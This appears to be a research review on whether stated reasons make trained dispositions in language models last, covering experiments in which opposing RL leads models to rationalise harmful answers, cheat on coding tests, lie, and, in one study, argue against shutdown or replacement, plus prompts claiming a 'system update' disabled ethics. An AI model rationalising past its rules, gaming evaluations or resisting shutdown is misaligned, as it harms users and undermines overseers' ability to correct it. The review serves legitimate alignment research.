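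The opposing RL rewarded harmful answers to requests reworded as maths problems and penalised harmful answers to the same requests in ordinary wording. Every version of the constitution stated that a harmful request stays harmful however it is phrased, so the RL rewarded breaking a rule that plainly covered the reworded requests. In some runs, the researchers also graded answers to all other prompts by how well they followed the constitution. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to reworded requests not seen in training.

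| | Before opposing RL | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Constitution-trained models | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Original model, constitution rewarded on other prompts | 8% | 67% | Not run |
| Constitution-trained models, constitution rewarded on other prompts | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

After 120 steps, 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers followed arguments that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. The constitution-trained models had therefore not simply lost the rule. In one case, a model reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon", and in another, that a fraud was acceptable because nobody would be physically hurt. The original model more often worked through the request as an ordinary optimisation problem and offered no justification.

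Part of that difference probably arises because the constitution-trained models consult rules more often, which gives them more occasions to explain those rules away. They called the request harmful, or asked whether to answer it, before about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, compared with about 24% for the original model. But this can't account for the whole difference, because among the answers where the question did come up, the constitution-trained models still narrowed the rule in about 72% of cases, compared with 25% for the original.

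Another model classified the reasoning, and its labels largely matched those of a second judge from a different developer. The difference between the models is therefore fairly reliable, but it doesn't show that the justifications caused the harmful answers. The network could have in effect determined its answer before generating the justification in its chain of thought.

A further experiment gives some evidence that the reasoning matters. The researchers began the model's chain of thought with either a sentence that checked the request against its constitution or one that restated the problem. The outcome differed in 677 of 3,458 paired tests. The model refused only after the constitution sentence in 524 of these, and only after the restatement in the other 153. The constitution sentence thus added a net 371 refusals, or about 11% of the tests. Putting the whole constitution in the prompt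 also lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 trained models, but most of the effect of the opposing RL remained.

This bears on the idea that surviving reasons can restore an old disposition. Here the old disposition was good, and reminding the model of its rules restored only a small part of it. The surviving rules already included the exception, so when the model recalled them, it often recalled the exception too.

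### What slowed the change

The gap at 60 steps may reflect only the constitution-trained models' lower starting rates, rather than resistance. They began at or below 1.4%, so although they had moved less in percentage points by then, they had moved at least 4.7 in log-odds, compared with 4.0 for the original model. By 120 steps they had moved about as far as the original model in percentage points and further in log-odds.

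The rule against harm does not seem to have caused the delay either. Khursheed and colleagues removed it from the bare-rules constitution, removed the matching criteria from the graders, and repeated the training. Before opposing RL, the new model gave harmful answers to less than 1% of the reworded requests, as did the models trained with the rule. After 60 steps, its rate was 59%, compared with averages of 55% to 64% for the three constitutions with the rule. Something else in the training had made the model more cautious, and that caution slowed the opposing RL about as much as an explicit rule did.

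A low starting rate could produce such a delay by itself, because RL would at first have fewer harmful answers to reward. If 8% of answers were harmful, about 49% of groups of eight would contain at least one, compared with about 11% if the rate were 1.4%. Partial marks from the grader would have narrowed that difference.

Rewarding the constitution on the other prompts made a larger difference in the rates. After 60 steps, the constitution-trained models had reached 16–32%, compared with 67% for the original model under the same kind of reward. A developer would care about that gap, but the starting points were again unequal. The original model's log-odds rose by 3.1, and the constitution-trained models' rose by at least 2.6 to 3.5, depending on the run. These figures show that continued support for a rule can delay its failure well past the point at which it fails in the original model,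 but not that prior training and continued reward together produced extra resistance.

The constitution's effect also weakened when the RL did not reward harm. When the researchers replaced the reworded harmful requests in the RL with harmless ones, the rate of harmful answers to reworded test requests rose to about the original model's starting rate. Further training removed most of the added caution without penalising it, as with the unused Python 4 rules in Baines and colleagues' experiment.

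### Cheating on code, and honesty elsewhere

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for passing coding tasks, which they could do by cheating. They then tested the models on different tasks that could be passed only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions. On one set of these tasks, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The models with constitution training also learned to cheat, although their constitutions told them never to game an evaluation.

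The researchers then mixed in questions from the constitution, some of them about gaming a measure, and rewarded answers that followed the rules. The models cheated no less on the coding tests, but they cheated less on short written tasks where they were told of an exploitable grading method, such as scoring a thank-you note by how often it contains words like "grateful". Their rates on those tasks were 26% and 24%, compared with 37% when the researchers had mixed in ordinary chat instead.

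Even without the added questions, the constitution-trained models cheated on the written tasks about half as often as the original model after both had learned to cheat on code. This fits the prediction that a disposition survives outside the cases used in training. But the constitution-trained models had also cheated less on those tasks beforehand. Their advantage lasted, but the result doesn't show whether it was harder to remove than an equally strong habit in the original model.

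The comparison is closer for honesty, because the constitution-trained models finished their training lying about as often as the original model on a test that pressures models to state things they believe are false. RL that rewarded harmful answers then made the original model lie more but barely changed the others. The starting rates matched only roughly, because some of the runs began from an earlier stage at which lying was less common. Still, this is the best evidence in the study that character training can limit the side effects of a later reward.

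The protection was uneven. The RL on harmful requests made every model take harmful actions more often in simulated office tasks. In the assigned-rules model, lying rose from 19% to 29% after RL that rewarded cheating on code. But it also rose to 25% after RL on ordinary bug-fixing, so opposition to the rules probably accounts for only part of the increase.

Of the two marker preferences, the models mostly kept their taste in cheese, while their preference for American companies often weakened, even when the RL was unrelated to either. After RL on ordinary bug-fixing, the two models tested chose the American company 60% and 77% of the time, having almost always chosen it before. One of them had learned a constitution that justified the cheeses by their benefit to America. If its taste in cheese had depended on that reason, it should have weakened along with the preference for American companies.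 The comparison is loose, since a fixed list of cheeses is probably easier to retain than a general attitude, but the taste in cheese does not seem to have depended much on its stated reason.

### Rules without reasons, by authority and by value

The three constitutions contained the same rules but gave different motivations for following them, so the study is one of the few to vary reasons before applying opposing RL.

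| Constitution | Motivation for the rule against harm |
|---|---|
| Bare rules | None |
| Assigned rules | The constitution assigns it, and only OpenAI can change the constitution |
| Value-grounded rules | Harm would weaken the world's trust in American AI |

The models had learned these motivations. When the researchers asked why they preferred an American company, the assigned-rules model usually cited its constitution and the value-grounded model cited benefits to America. Yet all three models became about equally harmful under the main form of opposing RL, and they argued their way around the rule about equally often and in the same way. The assigned-rules model produced arguments for an exception even though its constitution stated that such arguments, however compelling, were for OpenAI to consider.

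The three models performed similarly except when the researchers rewarded the constitution only on requests in ordinary wording. In that test, the assigned-rules model reached 25–31% after 60 steps, while the bare-rules model reached 45–58% and the value-grounded model 53–65%. If anything, an appeal to authority held up better in that case than an appeal to values. The pattern did not recur across the other tests, and Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the motivation made little difference.

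That conclusion does not show that reasons have no effect. The researchers ran character training only once for each constitution, so a chance difference in that training could hide a real difference between motivations or create a false one. The results on cheating were also so noisy that an effect of reasons would have to be very large to be detected. On one set of coding tests, the assigned-rules model cheated 52% of the time after opposing RL and the value-grounded model 13%, but the researchers still could not distinguish that gap from the variation between repeated runs.

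The value-grounded constitution also justified its rule against harm in an unusual way. It relied mainly on America's competitive position and only briefly mentioned the people who might be hurt. A reason closer to the rule's purpose might make it harder for the model to reclassify a harmful request as harmless. Other studies that vary the stated reasons have found larger effects on how a disposition spreads.

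The researchers used only one model, with 20 billion parameters, and trained it through low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and learn a small set of additions. For a weight matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, an adapter of the rank they used has 192,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 9 million in the full matrix. Full training might establish a constitution more deeply, or it might let opposing RL remove it more thoroughly.

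### Motivated reasoning in other models

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B Instruct models after training a tendency into each with RL and then adding written principles that opposed it to the prompt. One model learned to comply with harmful requests, while the others learned harmless preferences for safe or risky options, or for immediate or delayed rewards.

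Over ten rounds of training, all the models increasingly disregarded the principles, and their reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to support the trained choice. In one example, a model trained to prefer safety was instructed to seek the highest potential benefit. It could take a path with a good chance of hidden treasure or one that guaranteed tools for mindfulness. It chose the tools, after reasoning that the certainty of finding them was itself the highest potential reward. A model trained to prefer risk chose the riskier option under principles that favoured caution, and its reasoning played down the danger as manageable.

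Because the effect appeared for both risk and caution, it can't depend on anything specific to harm or safety training. Its size is less certain, partly because the prompt for the harmless preferences asked the model what it thought was right before it worked through the principles, which gave it a conclusion to defend. Without that request, motivated reasoning still increased, but by less. The model that rated the reasoning also seems to have overcounted motivated reasoning. In one setting, it rated only 45% of the responses mostly genuine after the first round, although nearly 60% of the answers had followed the principles.

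Rationalisation can also appear in a chain of thought that was not itself trained. Khursheed and colleagues cite *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025), which found that models fine-tuned on malicious answers without reasoning rationalised their misbehaviour once reasoning was switched on. The training was supervised and contained no reasoning, so the models can't have learned these justifications through RL or by imitation. They must have constructed them from what they already knew, to suit the answers they had learned to give. This suggests that corrective fine-tuning on answers alone may also change the reasoning, without giving a developer any control over how.

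A comparison by Colognese and Ward (2026) bears more closely on the prediction about strong character. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Colognese and Ward gave models characters that favoured cheating, opposed it or were neutral, then trained them with RL that rewarded cheating. The anti-cheating models that learned to cheat showed more motivated reasoning. They were also more likely to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a conflict between character and reward doesn't always produce a justification. The characters came from supervised fine-tuning on a single trait, whereas Khursheed and colleagues used several rules and three stages of training. Both methods produced the same tendency, so it is less likely to be the result of one particular constitution.

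The habit can also pass to models that never had the RL. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-9B that favoured gambles and sometimes rationalised choosing them against a rule. Supervised fine-tuning on this model's reasoning and answers made other models rationalise too, including models from two other families. This could happen even when the training examples allowed either choice. No answer in those examples broke a rule, so filtering the data for rule-breaking would have removed nothing.

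### From corrupting good rules to correcting bad ones

Khursheed and colleagues used bad rewards to train against good rules, while corrective fine-tuning uses good rewards to remove a bad disposition. RL works the same way in both cases. The update depends on what the model writes and what the grader rewards, so a model could in principle justify giving up flattery just as theirs justified giving up a rule against harm.

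Howe and Carroll's results support this symmetry for harmless preferences. In their experiment, RL came before the written principles, and the model's reasoning bent the principles to fit the RL. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the constitution came before the opposing RL, and the reasoning still bent the rules to fit the rewards. The reasoning therefore doesn't always fit whichever training or instruction came first. If the same holds for correction, RL that rewards frankness should shift a flattering model's reasoning toward frankness, whatever reasons it learned earlier.

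The route to the new behaviour may differ, though. A model trained to avoid harm rarely writes that it will now cause some, so rationalisation is an easier way for it to earn reward. A flattering model can easily write that a plan is weak and that the founder ought to know, because pretraining and ordinary assistant training have made that thought familiar. RL can therefore reward an open change in its reasoning. Rationalisation would be more likely if the developer had trained the model to consult a rule to be encouraging before every answer, because the model might then reach "this case is an exception" more easily than "the rule is wrong".

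The opposing RL also encouraged exceptions, because a model could do well only by treating the same request differently in its two wordings, and a narrowed rule describes that difference. A developer correcting flattery would normally reward frankness in every training example and never reward praise for a weak plan. If the examples were all business plans, the training would not cover essays or diagnoses, but it would not reward the model for continuing to flatter people about them either.

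The chain of thought may give a developer some warning of which change has occurred. Khursheed and colleagues suggest looking during training for reasoning in which a model argues its way out of its rules. In a correction, the equivalent would be a model that answers frankly but still starts its reasoning from the need to encourage founders, then makes an exception for this one. A developer who saw this would have reason to test the model on essays and diagnoses before concluding that the flattery has gone, and to add frank examples of those kinds if it hasn't.

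## Whether the stated reasons do the work

Reasons can entrench a disposition only if the reasons themselves affect what the model does. Training answers that contain reasons usually differ from plain ones in other ways. They are longer, a stronger model has often written them, and they may make clearer when the behaviour applies. Any of these differences could help explain why Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15% after training on plain good conduct, but to about 3% when the training answers discussed the ethics.

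To isolate the effect of the stated reasons, an experimenter would have to vary only the reasons and keep everything else the same. The experiment could then measure either transfer, which is whether the behaviour appears in situations absent from the training data, or survival, which is whether it remains after later training. Evidence of transfer is not evidence of survival, because a model could flatter people on every subject and still lose the habit after training on a few hundred frank answers. Most of the available comparisons measure transfer.

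### A rule stated before the answer

The boxing experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy has the most closely matched training sets. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 150 maths problems with short worked solutions, and the two sets differed only in the opening sentence about boxing. That sentence led the model to box most of its answers to non-maths questions as well.

They then excluded the boxed answer from the loss, so the model was trained to write the sentence and the working but not directly trained to write the box. It still boxed 97% of its answers to non-maths questions. A stated policy can therefore produce a behaviour that was not directly trained.

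The content of the sentence explains only part of the effect, because other opening sentences also increased boxing.

| Opening sentence in each training answer | Non-maths answers boxed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Various inert sentences | 21.5–24.7% |
| The model always puts full effort into every question | 44.5% |
| This question is one of a larger set of problems | 62.5% |
| The model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

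Mentioning the box added between 32 and 73 percentage points, depending on which of these sentences is used for comparison. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why the other sentences helped, but they suggest that the one about a larger set of problems may lead the model to treat even a request for gift advice as a problem with a formatted answer.

The boxing sentence also gives no reason for boxing, only a rule and its scope. The maths examples alone fit both "box the answers to maths problems" and "box every answer", and the model can learn from the sentence which is right. For the flattering model, the equivalent would be a statement that it always encourages people, with no argument that criticism is useless. Some of the transfer that researchers attribute to reasons may come from information about scope, which a rule can supply without a reason.

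### Taking out the reason and keeping the advice

De la Fuente and Conmy tested fuller reasons with two other behaviours, concern for animals and self-preservation. To test concern for animals, they had GPT-4.1 write 2,500 answers to everyday questions that involve animals, then rewrite them to make the moral reasons more explicit. GPT-4.1 also produced a stripped version, which kept the advice but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones. For a question about a harmless spider, all three versions recommend moving it outdoors. The original and the more explicit version mention that the spider may be able to suffer, while the stripped version gives avoiding a mess as the reason.

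The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on each version and tested them on 200 new prompts, which included roleplay and creative writing. The copies trained on moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than the original model or those trained on practical reasons. They did not bring up animals in answers about coding or factual science. All the training sets had the same questions and advice, so the difference came from how the answers justified the advice.

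However, the test measured nearly the same thing the researchers had removed from the training answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for concern about animal welfare, which the stripped training answers no longer expressed. A model that had learned only to mention suffering would score higher even if its advice hadn't changed. Scoring the recommendations alone would show whether the moral reasons also changed the model's advice.

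The self-preservation test came closer to measuring behavior. The researchers trained copies of the model on answers in favor of keeping it in operation, then ran 36 conversations in which another model raised the possibility of shutdown or replacement. The copies trained on the most explicit reasons resisted most. One of them, acting as a university help-desk assistant, kept recommending that it stay available during an account migration, even though the user repeatedly asked for only a short incident note.

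The stripped answers in this test still favoured keeping the system running, for reasons such as cost and disruption. The experiment therefore compared stronger reasons with weaker ones for the same conclusion. Neither experiment included a version without reasons, and the researchers did not try to train either behaviour away afterwards.

### Who wrote the reasons, and how well the model learned

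The effect of the reasons also depended on which model wrote them. De la Fuente and Conmy took the same initial answers and had either GPT-4.1 or the small model rewrite the reasoning. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced more of both behaviours but also damaged the model's abilities more. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the original model scored 73–74%. It scored 67–69% after training on its own rewrites and 57–60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.

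The damage was greater when the small model found the text less likely. Supervised fine-tuning pushes harder toward unlikely tokens, so unfamiliar writing may change a model more, regardless of the reasons it contains. If a stronger model writes the reasons in one training set and the student writes the plain answers in the other, the first set could produce a stronger disposition only because its text is less familiar to the student.

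Adding reasons can also make a model learn a task less well. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 18 tasks, either on answers alone or on answers preceded by reasoning that GPT-3.5 had written. The reasoning raised accuracy by more than 40% on four maths datasets, but accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. These experiments tested skill in a small, old model and did not directly measure dispositions. Still, given these results, an experimenter can't assume that two models trained on the same answers, one with reasons and one without, begin correction with equally strong habits.

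### Reasons in documents

Li and colleagues' cheese experiment controls for the subject of the documents and for the later fine-tuning, so it is good evidence that the content of a reason can determine how a preference spreads. But both copies of the model were given a reason, so comparing them doesn't show how far the preference would have spread without one.

Documents can also have large effects in studies that do not vary the reasons they give. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining lowered its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved systems raised the rate to 51%. The good documents also helped on questions that no document had been written to match. Separating the effect of the reasons from the effect of the rest of the text would require another set of documents that described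 the same good conduct without explaining it.

De la Fuente and Conmy's survival test on two of Li and colleagues' models has a similar limitation. The midtrained version kept more of its good behaviour during unrelated training, but both versions had learned from Claude's chains of thought, which approached questions through a philosophy of impermanence. The version that lost more had therefore also trained on explicit reasoning, but not on the documents.

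The two versions also had different strengths and weaknesses before the unrelated training. In a separate evaluation at that stage, the version without midtraining misbehaved in 12.3% of tests and the midtrained version in 4.3%. The midtrained version did better overall because it never took data out without permission, while the other version did so in 20% of the tests for that behavior. The midtrained version did worse in tests of whether it would cause a death, misbehaving in 8.7% of them compared with 4.7% for the other version.

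Ordinary training data can make a behaviour last longer too. De la Fuente and Conmy mixed about 3,000 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to generic questions into roughly 10,000 examples that taught the good behaviour. The added answers were unrelated to the behaviour, but it survived later training better with them than without them. In an earlier run, they trained on the same kind of answers only after the model had learned the behaviour, and misbehaviour rose to 41%, about the original model's level. A behaviour's survival can therefore depend heavily on what else is in the training data and when the model sees it, even when the reasons stay the same.

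### Rewarding moral reasoning and moral action

RL allows a different comparison, because a developer can reward either what a model does or how it reasons about what to do. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in a single round by betraying the other, but both do better if they keep cooperating. The two main rewards were

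R = payoff from the game + 0.5 × score for moral action

R = payoff from the game + 0.5 × score for moral reasoning

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the reasoning from 0 to 4. Singh then put the models in stories with ethical choices and added prompt instructions that pushed them to behave badly. One instruction told the model to act as a scheming character from *Game of Thrones*, and another claimed that a system update had switched off its ethics.

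The main experiment used Gemma-2-27B, with 205 stories and five training runs for each reward. Every model except the untrained one saw similar instructions in a quarter of its training games. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean more ethical choices.

| Reward during RL | Score without pressure | Average rise under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random number from 0 to 4 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
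| Moral action | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Random rewards gave almost no protection, so neither RL in general nor practice with hostile instructions explains the result. The models rewarded for moral reasoning started slightly worse than those rewarded for moral action (0.045 versus 0.041) and ended better (0.075 versus 0.086), so they moved less on any scale that preserves order. Nearly all of their advantage came from two of the five kinds of instruction, the fictional character and the fake update.

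But the reasoning reward gave the models more training signal than the action reward. Gemma-2-27B already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so the action score was positive for only 10 of 3,040 answers, while the reasoning score applied to every answer. The reasoning reward's advantage may come from this more frequent feedback. The reasoning score also depended partly on whether the reasoning supported the chosen action, and the model may have learned the judge's other preferences from it. In an earlier test on the smaller Gemma-2-9B, the average rise was 0.061 after rewarding reasoning and 0.046 after rewarding action, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

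All the pressure in these tests came from prompts. Singh did not fine-tune the finished models toward selfish choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding moral reasoning would help a disposition survive later training. A model can ignore an instruction to be cruel and still change quickly when training rewards cruelty.

### Beliefs learned without explanations

A disposition can spread widely even when the training answers do not explain it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They tested whether reactions that stem from one belief about oneself would teach a model that belief. The six beliefs they used were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each.

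GPT-4o wrote about 343 replies from the standpoint of each belief, using the same situations and questions for all of them. Automatic screening removed replies in which the speaker explained their own thinking, and at most 1.2% of the remaining replies contained words that named the belief. The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each situation has six possible replies, one for each belief. They focused on five kinds of response that were not requested in training, including rules for living, ways of coping and explanations of why something happened.

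Before training, the models chose a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as they would by chance. After training, they chose the trained belief 31–41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect. Training only on the replies from which the belief was hardest to infer had a smaller overall effect, but the effect spread to the other kinds of response in about the same proportion.

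The training also changed how the models handled factual questions, although none of the training replies involved any. Models trained on reactions from someone who feels incapable were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to answer "I don't know" as those trained on reactions from someone with the opposite belief. The comparison used questions that both versions answered correctly when "I don't know" was not an option.

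Transfer therefore doesn't require stated reasons. This fits the motive reinforcement thesis, which holds that examples without explanations also teach a model something like a motive, so putting the reasons into words might change little. Wu and colleagues did not train a version on reactions with explanations, so their study can't show how much explanations would have added.

The belief also spread less when the model learned the sentences as another person's thoughts, or as examples on a therapy worksheet, than when it learned the same sentences as its own replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rise was 22.0 points for its own replies, 16.5 for another person's thoughts and 11.2 for the worksheet. The formats differed in other ways, but the result suggests that reasons in documents may have less influence than the same reasons in a model's answers.

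The study provides little evidence about whether the effect survives later training. When Wu and colleagues changed the model's role, the effect remained at 44–88% of its original size. They also found that replacing some of the training replies with replies based on another belief made the trained belief less distinct than replacing them with neutral ones. But they trained the models on this mixture from the start, and did not train a finished model on contrary reactions.

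### What happens when researchers erase a reason

Even if a model gives a reason every time it acts, its behaviour may not depend on that reason. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its answer. Many tests of faithfulness edit the chain, for example by inserting a mistake to see whether the answer changes. But deleting a fact from the chain leaves it in the weights, where the model may still use it.

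Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, proposed a test of parametric faithfulness, meaning whether a model's chain of thought matches what the model relies on in its weights. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a chain of thought and kept the questions on which both answers agreed. For each sentence of the chain, they started from the original model, trained it to make that sentence's main words less likely (a procedure called unlearning), and asked the question again without a chain. They counted the chain as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer.

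Across four small models and four sets of questions, 22% to 71% of chains passed. The models kept about 95% or more of their answers to other questions from the same set, and their general knowledge hardly changed. When an answer changed, the model's new chain of thought also supported a different answer in most of the cases the researchers checked. Tutek and colleagues treat the pass rate as a lower bound on faithfulness, because unlearning may fail to remove a reason, or the model may reach the same answer another way.

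The test gives each chain several chances to pass by accident, though. On one set of questions, Llama-3-8B changed about 2.3% of its answers to unrelated questions after each erasure. If accidental changes were independent and equally common on the target question, a chain of k sentences would pass by accident with probability

1 − (1 − 0.023)ᵏ

which is 11% for five sentences and 21% for ten. The test also checks the answer after each of five rounds of unlearning, which allows further accidents.

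Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, measured how often such changes happen. For each reasoning step, they instead erased either an irrelevant sentence of similar length or the step's own words in random order. The results below are for Llama-3-8B, averaged over the same four sets of questions.

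| What the researchers erased | Chains that passed |
|---|---|
| The reasoning step | 36.3% |
| The same words, shuffled | 24.7% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 22.1% |

Subtracting the rate for irrelevant sentences leaves 14.2 percentage points. If genuine and accidental changes occur independently, the genuine rate r satisfies 0.363 = 1 − (1 − 0.221)(1 − r), which gives about 18%. Either calculation supports no more than about half of the original figure. The difference was much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more alternative ways to reach an answer, but they have not tested this. They also warn that a model may work out a shuffled sentence's meaning, so the shuffled-sentence control could subtract too much.

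Some sentences in a chain also state the answer. In one of their examples, the question asks which object refracts light, and the last step names eyeglasses as a great example. Making that step less likely may directly suppress the answer "eyeglasses", even if the model never relied on the earlier steps. A changed answer would then be poor evidence that the reasoning mattered.

Different tests of faithfulness also give partly different results. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to write chains that scored well on one test, then measured them on others. Training for parametric faithfulness improved scores on tests that don't change the model's weights in 47 of 55 comparisons. But training for one of four tests that alter the written chain improved scores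 on another of the four in only 96 of 144 comparisons.

These studies used questions about science, sport and logic and did not test dispositions, but their method could be adapted to the flattering model. A researcher could take two copies of the model, then erase the idea that criticism seldom changes a plan from the first copy and an irrelevant sentence of the same length from the second. If flattery fell equally in both, the stated reason would probably not be what sustains it. If flattery fell more in the first copy, the researcher could then test whether that reason also slows correction.

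### Transfer and resistance compared

There is moderately strong evidence that stated reasons help trained behaviour transfer to new situations. In experiments on quite different behaviours, changing the stated reason while keeping the preference or advice the same changed what a model did or said in new situations. The size of the effect is uncertain because a rule given without reasons can also extend a behaviour to new situations, and a model can infer an attitude that is never explained in its training data.

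The evidence that reasons add resistance is weak. The most direct test is still Khursheed and colleagues' comparison of three constitutions, which found little difference between rules with and without reasons but could easily have missed a moderate effect. A better test would be to train several matched pairs of flattering models, with reasons in the data of only one model in each pair, and then train every model on the same frank answers.

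## Whether reasoning while answering hardens a view

Researchers can copy the firefighter experiment most closely inside a single conversation. A model takes a position, reasons about it, and is then told that the evidence for it no longer holds, as the students were in their debriefing. Such an experiment can show whether reasoning makes a model slower to change its answer. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't show whether fine-tuning would remove the disposition behind the answer.

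The results are indirect evidence about fine-tuning. If reasoning strengthens a model's initial inclination, a model that tends to flatter will give fewer frank answers when it reasons first, leaving fewer for RL to reward.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for such a push using a property of ideal reasoning. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 70% but expects to put it at 80% after thinking longer. The forecaster already has grounds for saying 80%, so 70% was not their best estimate. If b is the present probability and Δb is the change that further thought or evidence brings, an ideal reasoner satisfies

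E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p

Only the average change has to be zero, so one direction can be more likely than the other. If someone is 90% sure that an event will happen tomorrow, their confidence will probably rise by 10 points, but it has a one-in-ten chance of falling by 90, and 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

To test models for it, He and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes in belief across many questions:

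Δb = β₀ + M·b + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score:

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean of Δb)(bᵢ − mean of b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean of b)²

If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the starting belief does not predict the change, and M should be zero apart from random variation. A positive M means that high starting beliefs rise more, or fall less, than low ones. Suppose a model estimates the chance that each of four business plans will succeed, then reasons for one step.

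| Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | −3 |
| 40% | 39% | −1 |
| 60% | 61% | +1 |
| 80% | 83% | +3 |

The starting beliefs average 50% and the changes average zero. The numerator is therefore 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.02, and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.2, so M is 0.1. If each estimate's distance from 50% grew by 10% at each of five steps, the 80% estimate would reach about 98% and the 20% estimate would fall to about 2%.

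The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast real events, judged opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model did these tasks with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing belief. Of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction that used a chain of thought, 51 had a positive score. The average per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions.

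All three negative scores came from models told to argue only for their existing belief about a paper. That is odd if the score measures stubbornness, but the instruction may have produced beliefs so close to 0 or 1 that they had little room to become more extreme.

He et al. call a positive score "belief entrenchment", but they didn't try to correct the models in their experiment. They also didn't test the models without reasoning, so the experiment can't show that reasoning made any model more committed than answering directly would have.

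DeepSeek R1 was the only reasoning-trained model of the six, and its beliefs drifted significantly less than the others' did. On opinions, with no special instruction, it scored 0.050, while DeepSeek V3 scored 0.116. This is evidence against the idea that training a model to reason entrenches its first view. However, the evidence comes from one model, and He and colleagues say they have not studied such training systematically.

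They also had two copies of a model debate opposite sides of a question, which resembles counter-explanation. On forecasts, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. But on papers, the debate score was higher than the chain-of-thought score in 13 of 18 comparisons, so arguing both sides was not a reliable remedy.

### Whether a predictable change must be irrational

A positive score can come from a poor first estimate followed by good reasoning. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance of success to each of 50 plans and a 40% chance to each of another 50, when 80% of the first group and 20% of the second will succeed. After reasoning, it changes its estimates to 80% and 20%. The estimates have moved predictably in the direction they already leaned, and M is 2, far higher than anything in the study. But the model has become more accurate, and its Brier score, the average squared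 gap between the stated probability and the outcome, has improved from 0.20 to 0.16. The model's mistake was in its first estimates, since an ideal reasoner would not have started at 60%.

He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate in settings where the score was further from zero. Where it was near zero, the forecasts' Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 you get by always saying 50%. Where it was 0.04, their Brier score was slightly worse than 0.25. This suggests that hesitant first guesses are not the whole explanation. But this comparison is between settings. Within settings, beliefs tended to move slightly closer to the truth during reasoning, so they could have drifted predictably and still improved a little. The researchers did not establish a link between the score and accuracy for papers, and for opinions there was no agreed truth to check against.

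The slope also doesn't show whether beliefs rise or fall overall. If β₀ is −0.12 and M is 0.1, a belief of 80% falls to 76% and a belief of 20% falls to 10%. The score is positive even though the model has become less sure of the view it held at 80%.

The way the researchers measured belief is another reason for caution. They had GPT-4o read each chain of thought and give its own estimate of the answer after every step, rather than asking the models for probabilities. The score therefore measures how far the reasoning would move a reader, which may differ from how far it moved the model. Estimates from other models and two human raters correlated well with GPT-4o's, but these also measure the effect on a reader.

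### How a chain of thought settles on one answer

Another way to study the effect of reasoning is to give one model's chain of thought to a different model. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with seven reasoning-trained models in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used questions on which people disagree, such as whether one sentence follows from another, each with answers from 100 people. They gave a model its own chain or another model's, then recorded the probability it assigned to each option.

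They then compared average accuracy across all pairings of models and chains. About 99% of the variation between pairings depended on which model wrote the chain, and almost none on which model read it. This does not mean that a chain explains 99% of each answer, but it does show that a finished chain can largely override what the model reading it would otherwise have chosen.

Most of this influence came at the end of the chain. On one set of questions, the chain accounted for 4% of the variation in accuracy at the halfway point, 65% after nine-tenths of the text, and 99.5% once it was complete. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a chain usually ends by stating its conclusion, which the model then follows.

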